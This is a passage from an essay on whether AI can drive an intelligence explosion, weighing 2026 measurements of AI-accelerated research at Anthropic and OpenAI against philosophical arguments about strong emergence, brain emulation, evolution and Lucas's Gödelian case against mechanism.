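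The comparison depends on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic. Every extra 400 points multiplies the expected odds of winning by ten, so linear growth in ratings means exponential growth in odds. Thorstad invites his opponents to produce a measure of performance that grows exponentially, and one now exists. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures software tasks by how long they would take a person and finds the longest that AI can complete reliably. The length of tasks that AI could complete 80 per cent of the time rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to about four hours in early 2026. But a longer task is not proportionately more difficult, and there is no agreed scale for how many times more intelligent one system is than another. The growth model avoids this problem only when A is something countable, such as the number of AI researchers that a given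 computer can run.

Some of Thorstad's doubts concerned evidence that did not exist in 2024. Developers have since begun to publish data on how much AI speeds up their own research.

### Anthropic's acceleration

The most important result comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, a small team examined Anthropic's internal test scores, computing budgets and staffing data, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR found that Anthropic's index of overall AI ability, which combines scores from many tests, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

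Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising. The team was confident that training computation had not grown faster and so could not explain the change. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. It found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, though its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

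Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The published estimate is also fragile. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and that it falls to 1.4 when one includes other companies' models. The 1.4 figure matters because Anthropic used to lag behind its rivals. A company that is catching up can copy what others have found, so its progress may accelerate without any feedback from its own AI. METR lists Anthropic's unusually slow early growth among the reasons the estimate could be too high.

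In informal polls, employees using the best internal model gave a much larger figure, saying they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If all research effort had increased 12-fold and made progress 1.7 times as fast, λ would be only about 0.2, well below Ord's estimate of 0.5 to 0.7 for teams of agents. Either the employees overestimate their productivity, or something else, such as computing power for experiments, is holding the research back, or both.

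Anthropic's safety policy uses a formal definition of dramatically accelerated progress as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early-warning threshold in July. A few days before METR published its findings, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it might "imminently" meet the definition, according to the essay *Iron Makes Iron*.

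### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI reported on its own research in two documents called *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September and November. In October, its agents completed without human help an estimated 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Researchers had changed which tasks they gave to the agents, so better models may not account for all of the increase.

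Results depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and answered 72 per cent of technical questions correctly. They succeeded at only 29 per cent of tasks that involved building environments for training and testing models, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. By the bottleneck argument, the low figures matter more.

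Few of the main ideas came from the agents. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers who handled the first and largest stage of training credited people with every central idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of these researchers had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said Codex had supplied key insights, and another said their own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Colleagues who worked on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas.

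Employees value the help. In a survey of 101 of them, the typical respondent would have given up 40 per cent of their team for three months, or 30 per cent of its computing power, to keep the agents. Yet the effect on overall progress looks small. On OpenAI's version of a capability index from the research group Epoch AI, leading models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's own estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's figure is 17 per cent higher, but the periods and methods differ, so some of the gap may not reflect faster progress. OpenAI also warned in its September document that bottlenecks make overall progress slower than its measures of research activity suggest.

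### Whether the loop is strong enough

Naam estimated in September that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. On a scale where 1 is self-sustaining, as with r, that puts today's loop at 0.1 to 0.2. He argues that improving AI brings diminishing returns at every step, whoever does the research. He also saw no sign then that overall progress was speeding up, a view that METR's findings have since made harder to maintain.

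Much of Naam's case rests on how agents perform in real research. On OpenAI tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, they succeeded without help only 86 per cent of the time. In November, Naam calculated in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The task lengths predicted from standard tests are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He adds that between June and October, the length of tasks OpenAI's agents could handle grew much more slowly than forecasters had expected.

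Naam's figures are compatible with METR's, because an agent that often fails can still be very useful to someone who checks its work. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once. Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, not by working alone. Naam's data are good evidence that the loop cannot yet run without people, but weaker evidence about how much AI speeds up people's research.

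Economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose argument Noah Smith summarises in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, accept that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of it costs more than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Higher spending could explain much of the acceleration. This need not contradict METR, which ruled out faster growth in training computation but not in other spending. Some of the extra money also goes on running AI agents, and that part belongs to the feedback loop in which AI helps to improve AI.

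By contrast, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues on empirical grounds that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, also quoted by Smith, compares AI research to mathematics, where models went from failing at four-digit addition to solving a Millennium Prize problem in a few years. He thinks both fields reward persistence in making many small improvements. The comparison is more encouraging for software that a computer can test in minutes than for ideas that only a long and expensive training run can test.

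The strongest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario AI 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert METR's figures into a 1.7-fold acceleration caused by AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4 per cent chance of so large an effect by November. They now all expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, 2027 will probably bring an AI researcher that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers without AI. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

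Lifland and colleagues used several methods. Extending the recent trend in "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments, gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on automation gives late 2027, and extending employees' estimates of their productivity gives mid-2028. A full model that must match the 1.7-fold acceleration gives February 2027, or a later date if it must also match a 1.2-fold acceleration in May. The agreement among these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods rely on data from one company, and Lifland and colleagues say METR's report influenced them more than anything else. If the true acceleration is closer to 1.3-fold, much of their case for 2027 disappears.

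None of these measurements determines r, because AI assistance would speed up research for a while even in a loop too weak to sustain itself. Suppose people supply a steady amount of research effort and AI adds 1.4 times as much. Total effort is then 2.4 times what it was, and with λ at 0.6 progress becomes 1.7 times as fast, whatever the value of β. Once AI does nearly all the research, there are no more human tasks for it to take over, and further effort has to come from better AI or more computers. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.7, the growth rate would then fall by 13 per cent with each doubling of capability. One would expect an acceleration like Anthropic's both early in an intelligence explosion and before a one-time boost wears off. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to observe several generations of AI that did most of the work, with the supply of computers either fixed or carefully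 accounted for.

### Where an emergent ability would matter

One AI model writes code, designs an experiment or produces training examples, and people or other programs use these to train another model, which has different parameters and may write better code. This loop is usually called "recursive self-improvement", though the name can suggest that a single system improves itself unaided. Each step affects later ones through files and calculations that someone could record. Iron tools similarly help people to mine and smelt more iron, and nobody thinks that this requires a special power in the iron. *Iron Makes Iron* uses the term "weak recursion" for a technology that helps to produce itself in this way.

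A runaway doesn't require a new kind of cause either. Bedau's simulated populations adjusted their own mutation rates, and so changed how they evolved, using only rules for individual agents. Whether growth speeds up or slows down depends on the strength of the same links. If r rises from 0.9 to 1.1, a process that was slowing starts to accelerate, but the kinds of cause involved stay the same. The equation for A is a coarse-graining, a summary of millions of events in data centres and offices. Even if it turned out to be a poor summary, the events would be no less mechanical.

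A university lecture outline, *CS 2881r week 6 recursive self improvement*, describes the loop as "an emergent property of scaling laws", but scaling laws only predict a model's loss. They do not imply that a model with a lower loss will do research, or that anyone will use its results to train another model. The loop exists because companies deliberately use AI to develop AI, although competition may leave each company little choice.

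An emergent ability in the machine-learning sense, one that only larger models have, could still affect the loop a great deal, depending on where in the loop it appeared. If AI can do 90 per cent of research work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, research becomes ten times as fast. At 99 per cent it becomes 100 times as fast, and at 100 per cent people no longer limit it. A model that suddenly learned to choose good experiments, which OpenAI's researchers say they still do better than AI, might therefore matter more than a large improvement in coding. It could remove the last human bottleneck and make research effort depend mainly on AI and computers, though the work would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

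Other abilities could change the strength of the loop. If agents learned to divide up problems without duplicating work, λ would rise, which would raise r. An ability to predict an experiment's result from a much smaller experiment would save computing power and shorten each trip round the loop.

A sudden general increase in capability would affect later growth less than people might expect. Suppose a model turns out twice as capable as its developers predicted. If λ − β is 0.2, growth immediately becomes about 15 per cent faster and goes on accelerating. If it is −0.2, growth becomes 13 per cent slower, because some improvements that would have come later have already been made. Thorstad accepts that emergent abilities are real and that one or more leaps could in theory lead quickly to superintelligence, but he asks for a reason to expect leaps that large. The sudden gains that researchers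 have studied, in arithmetic or in continuing a repeated pattern, are not a reason to expect them.

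## Strong emergence and the mechanical origin of intelligence

People started the loop in which AI improves AI by designing the first networks and writing most of the text those networks learned from. A critic could accept that every calculation inside a network is mechanical and still object that its intelligence came from human thought. If human thought needs a cause that neurons do not supply, AI may only be reusing what that cause produced. Some careful philosophers have thought that nature could contain such causes.

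### Broad's emergent laws

The classic account of strong emergence comes from the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad. *Mechanism and Its Alternatives* (Broad, 1925) asks why living things behave so differently from everything else. Some biologists of his time attributed the difference to an "entelechy", an extra ingredient that living bodies supposedly contain and corpses lack. Broad thought this explanation possible but unsatisfactory. Chemists can move a group of atoms from one compound to another and see how the properties change, but nobody has moved an entelechy from a living body into a dead one.

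Without an extra ingredient, the difference has to come from how the parts fit together. A clock illustrates the mechanistic theory. Someone who has never seen one, but knows how springs and wheels behave in other machines, can work out what it will do from a description of its construction. On an emergent theory, nobody could predict a living body's behavior this way, even with complete knowledge of how its parts behave separately and in other combinations. We could learn how living bodies behave only by studying them.

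Mechanism and emergentism differ over the laws for combining parts. Even predicting how fast two taps will fill a tank requires such a law. If one tap alone delivers 5 litres a minute and the other 3, it does not follow logically that together they deliver 8, because taps on the same pipe may slow each other down. Mechanists believe that the same laws of combination hold everywhere, so people can learn them from simple cases and apply them to a brain. Emergentists believe that new laws apply at certain levels of organisation. Broad called these new laws "trans-ordinal" because they connect one order of complexity with the next.

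Emergence in this sense is regular. Broad's example was silver chloride, whose properties nobody in 1925 could derive from those of silver and chlorine. The compound's properties still appear whenever the two elements combine in the right way. If the emergent theory of chemistry is true, the law connecting these properties to the elements is a basic fact that does not follow from any other.

Broad imagined an archangel with unlimited mathematical ability who could see atoms, to separate real emergence from human ignorance. If chemistry is mechanistic, the archangel could predict that ammonia dissolves in water and what it does to the lining of the nose and the nerves behind it. But Broad was certain that the archangel could not predict what ammonia smells like, or that it smells at all, unless he had smelled it or someone had told him.

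Broad left open whether chemistry and life were emergent. Soon afterwards, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quantum chemistry and molecular biology began to break down the boundaries between the sciences that had made emergence attractive. His examples from behaviour have since become much less convincing, but philosophers still debate his example of the smell of ammonia.

### Consciousness as the one clear case

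A phenomenon is strongly emergent if nobody could deduce the facts about it from the lower level, even in principle. Chalmers thinks consciousness, the fact that being a person feels like something, is the only clear case.

He gives two reasons. A colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains could apparently still not deduce what it is like to see red. It also seems coherent to suppose a world physically identical to this one but without consciousness. If the facts about consciousness followed logically from the physical facts, the scientist could make the deduction and the other world would be a contradiction.

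Physicalists doubt that these thought experiments prove so much, because what people can deduce or imagine depends on their concepts. Some philosophers also argue that the most puzzling features of consciousness are illusions that any finite mind would probably have. Chalmers believes that an exact duplicate of a person's brain would have the same experiences, but he attributes this to extra laws of nature, similar to Broad's trans-ordinal laws, that link brain states to experiences.

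Chalmers does not extend this view to intelligence. He thinks that someone who knew all the physical facts and all the facts about consciousness, and could reason without limit, could deduce everything else, including biology and economics. In a 1990 note, he lists the evolution of intelligence alongside the Game of Life as a case of emergence in which the result can be deduced from lower-level facts, though perhaps with great difficulty.

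He also distinguishes emergent qualities from emergent behaviour. The smell of ammonia, a quality, could be strongly emergent even if every molecule in the brain moved exactly as ordinary physics predicts, but it would then have no effect on what anyone did. If behaviour were strongly emergent, some of the molecules would move differently. If intelligence is a matter of what a system can do, only strongly emergent behaviour would undermine a mechanical account of it. Chalmers's arguments about the colour-blind scientist and the unconscious world give no reason to believe that such behaviour exists. Wilson goes further than Chalmers and argues for a strongly emergent free will, which would presumably affect how people behave.

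### Kim's exclusion argument

In the 1990s the philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that higher-level causes have nothing left to do. Suppose a thirsty person reaches for a glass of water. Kim's argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, starts from five premises, which apply to this case as follows:

1. Dependence: thirst occurs only when some underlying brain state does, and that brain state guarantees it.
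2. Reality: thirst exists.
3. Efficacy: thirst makes things happen.
4. Distinctness: thirst is not the same thing as the brain state.
5. Closure: every physical effect has a purely physical cause.

The arm's movement is a physical effect, so closure implies that it has a physical cause, presumably the brain state. Efficacy implies that thirst causes it too. Distinctness implies that these are two causes, and each would have been enough without the other. The movement is then like the breaking of a window that two people happen to hit with rocks at the same moment. Such coincidences are possible, but this one would happen every time anyone acted on a mental state.

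The argument also applies when one mental state causes another. If thirst leads to a feeling of relief, the relief depends on a later brain state, which has a physical cause of its own. That physical cause produces the relief by producing the brain state, so thirst is again unnecessary.

Kim found so much coincidence unbelievable and gave up distinctness. Other philosophers give up a different premise:

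| Position | Premise given up | What it implies about thirst |
|---|---|---|
| Kim's reductionism | Distinctness | It is a physical state of the brain |
| Eliminativism | Reality | There is no such thing |
| Epiphenomenalism | Efficacy | It is real but never moves an arm |
| Substance dualism | Dependence | It belongs to a nonphysical mind |
| Strong emergence | Usually closure | It has a power that the brain's particles lack |

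Defenders of weak emergence accept all five premises and deny that the two causes compete. One reply is that each episode of thirst is a particular brain event, so only one cause is present. Thirst as a kind is still different from any one kind of brain event, because many different brain states can make a person thirsty. Another reply is that thirst has some of the causal powers of the underlying brain state and none of its own. Only one power then causes the person to reach for the glass, much as a program and the computer running it do not produce the answer separately.

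Another reply is that thirst explains the movement better than the exact brain state does, because the person would still have been thirsty and reached for the glass if a few neurons had fired slightly differently. In Bedau's example, a transit strike likewise explains why everyone was late better than a list of blocked cars does.

I think these replies answer the objection about coincidence. Two rocks hitting at once is a strange coincidence because either could have missed, but the brain state can't occur without the thirst. Critics can still ask why thirst should count as a separate thing if all its powers belong to the brain state. That dispute is about how to describe the brain, and both sides expect the same neurons to fire.

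Kim's argument does not refute strong emergence, because a believer in strong emergence can reject closure, one of the argument's premises. But the argument does show that the believer must accept a physical consequence. If thirst moves an arm through a new power, then matter somewhere in the brain moves in a way that the known physical causes do not fully explain.

### Looking for a new power

The philosopher Brian McLaughlin, whom the encyclopedia quotes, wrote in 1992 that there was "not a scintilla of evidence" for powers of this sort, but he did not think they would contradict physics. The basic equations of motion take forces or energies as inputs without specifying all of them in advance, and physicists have added new ones before, such as the weak nuclear interaction. A force that acted only inside brains would be a strange addition, but experiments could in principle detect it.

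Some philosophers think chemistry contains examples of strong emergence. David Yates argues that the bent shape of a water molecule gives it the power to line up with an electric field, and that this power belongs to the shape and not to the separate atoms. A sceptic can reply that someone who followed only the atoms and the forces between them would predict the same movement. If so, the shape simplifies the explanation without changing what happens, and this is an example of weak emergence.

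Nobody has tracked every particle in a working brain, so a small unknown influence could have escaped notice. But it would need to be large enough to make the difference between thinking and not thinking. The strongest evidence for it would be neurons doing something that ordinary causes can't explain, and nobody has found a case of this.

Another objection is that strong emergence collapses into something less interesting, because any new power of a whole could instead be a power that the parts always had but exercise only in that arrangement. Broad had already noticed this and thought the choice of description mattered little. That seems right for the origin of intelligence, because under either description, someone who had studied carbon and hydrogen only outside brains would make wrong predictions about brains.

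### The emulation argument

This bears directly on Chalmers's first argument that human-level AI is possible:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.

Emulating a brain means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly how the person behaves. The simulation might work neuron by neuron, or in finer detail if necessary. Chalmers supports the first premise, that the brain is a machine, by noting that every other organ appears to be one too. The second premise, that we will be able to emulate the brain before long, relies on the claim that a computer can simulate small-scale physical processes as closely as anyone likes. By "before long" he means within centuries.

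The argument cannot prove that the brain is mechanical, because that is one of its premises. But an emulation would be a good test of that premise. If an accurate simulation that used only ordinary physics behaved like a normal person, the brain would not need any strongly emergent power to do what it does. If every detail seemed right but the simulated person could not think, that would be evidence for strong emergence, which its believers now lack.

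Even a strongly emergent law might not stop the engineers. Once they knew the law, they could add it to the simulation if a computer could calculate its effects. Otherwise, they might still build a device that obeyed the same law, as Chalmers suggests for the non-algorithmic processes that Penrose proposes. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus denied that the brain follows symbolic rules but allowed that it might be mechanical in some other way, for instance as a network of simple units. Artificial neural networks now work much like this.

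Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, summarised the objections that critics raised in a journal symposium on Chalmers's paper. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield argued that the brain is not computational. Heylighen, who had tried to make the web learn, held that a brain is inseparable from its surroundings. The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky doubted that anyone can simulate small-scale physical processes as closely as Chalmers's argument requires.

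Chalmers replied to Heylighen that the simulation could include a body and a culture, though this would take more computing. He told Plotnitsky that people would probably simulate individual cells and their connections very well by 2100, and he allowed another century for the rest of the brain's structure and a third century for the body and environment. He admitted that these estimates were not science. None of the three objections depends on a nonphysical cause, and Heylighen's seems the easiest to meet, since nothing prevents an AI system from having a body or interacting with others.

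Emulating a brain would not by itself produce an intelligence explosion. A perfect copy of an average person would have average intelligence, so adding detail to an emulation would not make it more intelligent than the original. The copy might run faster or help researchers learn how brains work, but someone would still have to discover how to improve it.

Chalmers concedes that a form of dualism could defeat the argument if a nonphysical mind did much to produce behaviour and people could not imitate its contribution. He thinks the evidence is against this but does not consider the question entirely settled.

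The evidence against it has grown since he wrote in 2010. AI systems now write software and prove theorems, and they do it entirely through arithmetic on a computer. A dualist can still hold that a nonphysical mind helps people do mathematics, but it is now hard to argue that proving theorems requires one. The dualist's best remaining reply is that AI systems are recycling mathematics they learned from people. Answering that reply requires asking where human intelligence came from.

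### The evolutionary argument

Chalmers's second argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously", so people can produce it too, before long. The qualifier makes the inference easier to accept, because people can hope to copy a mechanical process but not a miracle. It also gives opponents another claim to dispute, since some believe that a non-mechanical cause helped evolution and others that evolution needed extraordinary luck.

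There is little evidence that intelligence had a non-mechanical cause. Mutation, inheritance and selection are ordinary processes, which Packard's model carries out on a computer, and biologists have found no stage in brain evolution that requires a different kind of cause. The possibility that intelligence arose through extraordinary luck has been harder to dismiss.

### How lucky evolution was

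*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) compares two possibilities. In the first, there is a smooth path from the first nervous systems to human intelligence, and most planets with life follow it. In the second, the path is so hard to find that only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. In both cases, everyone who asks which is true lives on a planet where evolution succeeded, so the existence of human beings seems to be no evidence for either.

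Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom explain the disagreement with a story in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. One of the people he creates finds that she is in one of the first ten rooms and wonders how the coin landed.

On the self-sampling assumption, she should reason as if she were a random pick from everyone God created. After heads she was certain to be in the first ten rooms, and after tails she had a 1 per cent chance, so heads is now 100 times as likely as tails. Under the self-indication assumption, her existence is also evidence that many people exist. Before she looks at her room number, this makes tails 100 times as likely as heads. The two effects cancel, so she should consider heads and tails equally likely.

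Applied to evolution, the self-indication assumption makes the smooth path overwhelmingly more probable, because that path would lead to 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers. This would support Chalmers's premise almost regardless of what biologists discover. But some find the assumption's implications too strong, since the same reasoning would require anyone who gives the slightest chance to an infinite number of observers like us to become certain of it. The self-sampling assumption doesn't favor the smooth path in this way, so anyone who uses it has to look for evidence that the selection effect could not have produced.

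Shulman and Bostrom find evidence about how readily intelligence evolves in other animals. Anyone asking the question must have ancestors who became intelligent, but this selection effect does not require octopuses to be clever too. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless developed large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, did something similar. One named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, are a third case.

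If evolution reached this level several times from such a simple start, that stretch of the path was probably not very hard. There are several gaps in the argument:

- Nervous systems themselves, which all these animals inherited, may have evolved only once. Their origin could have been a huge piece of luck.
- The common ancestor may have had some obscure feature that made later intelligence possible. Eyes evolved many times, for example, but all of them use proteins that an early ancestor already had.
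- An octopus's brain may work in a way that evolution could never extend to human intelligence, as a chess program plays well but is a dead end for most other purposes.
- No other animal has reached the human level. This is weaker evidence of difficulty than it looks, since the first species to get there might prevent others from following.

In slides on the same subject, Shulman reduces the possibilities to three: human intelligence evolves fairly easily once there are nervous systems, the last step from animals like crows and chimpanzees to humans is hard, or the common ancestor's brain was, by luck, unusually easy to extend.

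The timing of evolution is another clue, which Shulman and Bostrom take from the physicist Brandon Carter and the economist Robin Hanson. Suppose burglars have an hour to open several locks by trial and error, and the public hears only about those who succeed. Among the successes, a lock that normally takes ten hours and one that normally takes a million years both open in about the same fraction of an hour, so the opening times don't show which lock was harder. The more such locks there are, the closer to the deadline a successful burglar tends to finish.

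People evolved when roughly four fifths of the time in which Earth can support life had passed. If the path to intelligence contained *n* steps that each normally take longer than a planet has, then among planets where evolution succeeded, the share that finished at least as early as Earth is about

0.8^*n*.

For seven hard steps this is 21 per cent, and for 20 it is about 1 per cent. Evolution therefore probably did not need a long series of improbable steps. Probably at most one hard step occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. But the calculation cannot exclude a few extremely difficult steps, since it cannot distinguish them from ordinary hard ones.

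Carter himself inferred from the timing that evolution typically needs much longer to produce intelligence than a star like the Sun provides, and that Earth was lucky. There is no obvious reason why the two times should be similar, and if evolution typically needed much less time, intelligence would probably have appeared on Earth long ago.

Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument but does not defeat it. They were less hopeful about repeating evolution on a computer. They estimated that simulating a billion years of all the world's nervous systems in one year would take at least 10³¹ calculations a second, when the fastest computer of the time reached 10¹⁶. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, but nobody knew how much. Chalmers accepted that these worries were serious and made the evolutionary argument secondary to the argument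 from emulation.

The objection concerns how hard intelligence is to produce. Even if evolution produces it on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, it does so there through mutation and selection, so the objection doesn't undermine the reply to the dualist. It would matter more for AI if engineers had to retrace evolution's path, but they have made a lot of progress by training networks on text instead, without needing evolution's lucky accidents to happen again.

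### Intelligence measured by behaviour

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the singularity argument at the City University of New York before its publication and thought it very poor. He complained that Chalmers offered no positive reasons for his premises and left the audience to disprove them. He also objected to the condition "absent defeaters", which Chalmers attached to every step. If a defeater is anything that gets in the way, the conclusion is only that there will be a singularity unless something prevents it.

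The published paper answers both complaints, at least in part. It contains the arguments from emulation and evolution, and in it Chalmers counts something as a defeater only if it stops intelligent systems from using an ability they have, as a war would. If AI systems turned out to be unable to design better ones, that would mean Chalmers was wrong, not that a defeater had occurred.

Pigliucci also accused Chalmers of extrapolating from the growth of computing power without knowing what causes intelligence. In the paper, Chalmers agrees that hardware trends are a poor guide, because the right software is harder to find. Pigliucci pointed out that the computers of the day were extremely fast and nowhere near intelligent, which was a fair point then but is much weaker now. He also suggested that human intelligence may not be algorithmic in the way that computer programs are, but insisted that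 he was not defending dualism and that intelligence results from the activity of a physical brain. One can reject the singularity argument completely without believing in a non-mechanical cause of intelligence.

His remaining complaint was that Chalmers never said what intelligence is. The paper measures intelligence entirely by behaviour. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block had argued that even a perfect emulation of a brain might have no mind and understand nothing. Chalmers disagrees, but his definition doesn't require him to settle the question first. Good's loop doesn't either, because the next machine depends on its design, not on what its designer experienced.

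Whether machines would be conscious does not affect whether an intelligence explosion can happen. There are still good reasons to care about consciousness, and a critic can argue that it is the most important question. If superintelligent machines without consciousness replaced people, the result might be impressive but worth very little. Anyone who hopes to survive by having their brain copied into a computer also needs to know whether the copy would feel anything. Chalmers, who treats this question separately, thinks that a system with the same internal computational structure as a brain would be conscious too.

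It could be affected if intelligent behaviour requires consciousness. Greenfield thinks consciousness is crucial for understanding and wisdom. A definition cannot show she is wrong, because what an unconscious machine can do is a question of fact. Chalmers answers that even if consciousness helps produce behaviour, there is little reason to think a machine could not reproduce its contribution by other means.

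The critic's best evidence may be that people talk about consciousness. If consciousness is strongly emergent and has no effects, philosophers would have written exactly the same books about it had they never been conscious, which is hard to believe. If it is strongly emergent, as Chalmers holds, and does affect what people write, then physical causes alone do not account for everything a brain does, and closure is false. A physicalist avoids this conclusion by denying that consciousness is strongly emergent and treating its effects as the effects of neurons. Even a critic who won this dispute would have shown only that people need a non-mechanical cause to describe their experiences, and it would take a further argument to show that they need one to design a computer.

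## Arguments that minds do what no algorithm can

A critic can deny that a computer could be intelligent without believing in nonphysical minds or strongly emergent powers. A process can follow exact laws even though no algorithm could carry it out, as the accelerating Turing machine showed. If thinking is such a process, the brain may be a mechanism that no program can imitate. The best-known argument for this view comes from mathematical logic, and others come from biology and the study of complex systems.

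### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of starting statements, called axioms, with exact rules for deriving further statements. A proof is a finite series of steps that follow these rules, so a computer can check it. Given unlimited time, a computer could also list everything the system can prove. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statement about numbers unproved. He gave each statement and proof a code number, which let him use arithmetic to describe proofs. He then constructed a statement, G, that amounts to "This statement is not provable in the system".

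If the system could prove G, it could also prove that a proof of G exists, because it can check proofs. That contradicts G, so the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G, and since G is the statement that the system cannot prove G, G is true.

G is also equivalent to the claim that a certain computer program will run forever. The program lists the system's theorems one after another and stops if it ever finds a contradiction.

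A second theorem follows from the first. The reasoning above is simple enough for the system itself to carry out, so the system can prove that *if* it is consistent, G is true. If it could also prove that it is consistent, it could prove G, which the first theorem rules out for a consistent system. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

### Lucas's argument

The philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used the first theorem to argue that minds are not machines:

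1. A machine has a definite number of initial assumptions and types of operation. Someone could write these down as the axioms and rules of a formal system.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, there is a statement G that it cannot produce as true.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
4. The person can therefore do something that the machine cannot. Since this applies to every machine, no machine is a complete model of the mind.

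Adding G to the machine's axioms doesn't solve the problem, because it produces a different machine with a new G of its own. Giving the machine a rule for adding such statements endlessly also fails. A finite rule still specifies the whole list, so the enlarged system has a G that it can't prove. According to Lucas, random choices don't help either, because a machine that reasons properly may choose only among valid steps.

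Turing had objected that a person who beats one machine in this way has not beaten all machines at once. Lucas replied that he didn't need to beat them all at once. He compared the dispute to a game in which the mechanist goes first and must name a particular machine as the model of the mind. If a person can always find something that this machine can't do, the mechanist loses, even if the machine is better than people at nearly everything else.

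Lucas also discussed Turing's suggestion that minds resemble nuclear piles, in which little happens below a critical size. He accepted that a very complicated system of valves and relays might develop a mind of its own. But he thought that nobody could then work out its behaviour, even in principle, from its construction and the state of its parts, so he would no longer call it a machine. This is strong emergence, and Lucas, unlike Vinge, said explicitly that a network that woke up this way would need more than mechanism.

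However, even if his argument worked, it would show only that the mind is not computable, and an uncomputable mind could still be a mechanism.

### Whether people know that they are consistent

The standard reply is that step 3 is too strong. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true *if* the system is consistent, and the system can prove that conditional too. To prove more than the machine can, a person has to know that the machine is consistent. If the machine is supposed to model the person's own mind, they have to know that their own reasoning is consistent.

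Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, considers what would follow if a consistent formal system captured human reasoning. People could prove that the system's Gödel sentence, G, is true if the system is consistent, but they could not establish that the system is consistent, so they could not prove G. This seems to be the position people are in. Such a system might be as complicated as a brain, and nobody can tell by inspection whether something like that is consistent.

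The philosopher Paul Benacerraf made a related point in 1967. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, he argued that one must understand a system well to construct G for it. People understand some textbook systems that well, but they may never understand the one in their own heads. Lucas answered that other mathematicians and computers could help. They could help write G down, but that would not establish that G was true.

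The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people are inconsistent machines, to which Gödel's theorem does not apply. Lucas replied that an inconsistent system can prove anything, whereas people reject most claims and correct their contradictions when they notice them. He also thought that people must assume they are consistent in order to think at all.

These are good reasons to think that people try to be consistent, but they do not show that people succeed. Lucas mentions that informal set theory, which had seemed like common sense, turned out to contain a contradiction. And someone may have to assume something without knowing that it is true. Lucas nearly concedes this when he writes that a mind could not conclude that it was consistent if it were a machine, but that this restriction would not apply to a mind that was not a machine. People who do not know which kind of mind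 they have cannot use their confidence in their own consistency to find out.

C. H. Whiteley showed in 1962 that people have blind spots similar to those of machines. His example was the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so it is true. Everyone except Lucas can consistently say so, but nobody would conclude from this that Lucas has a different kind of mind.

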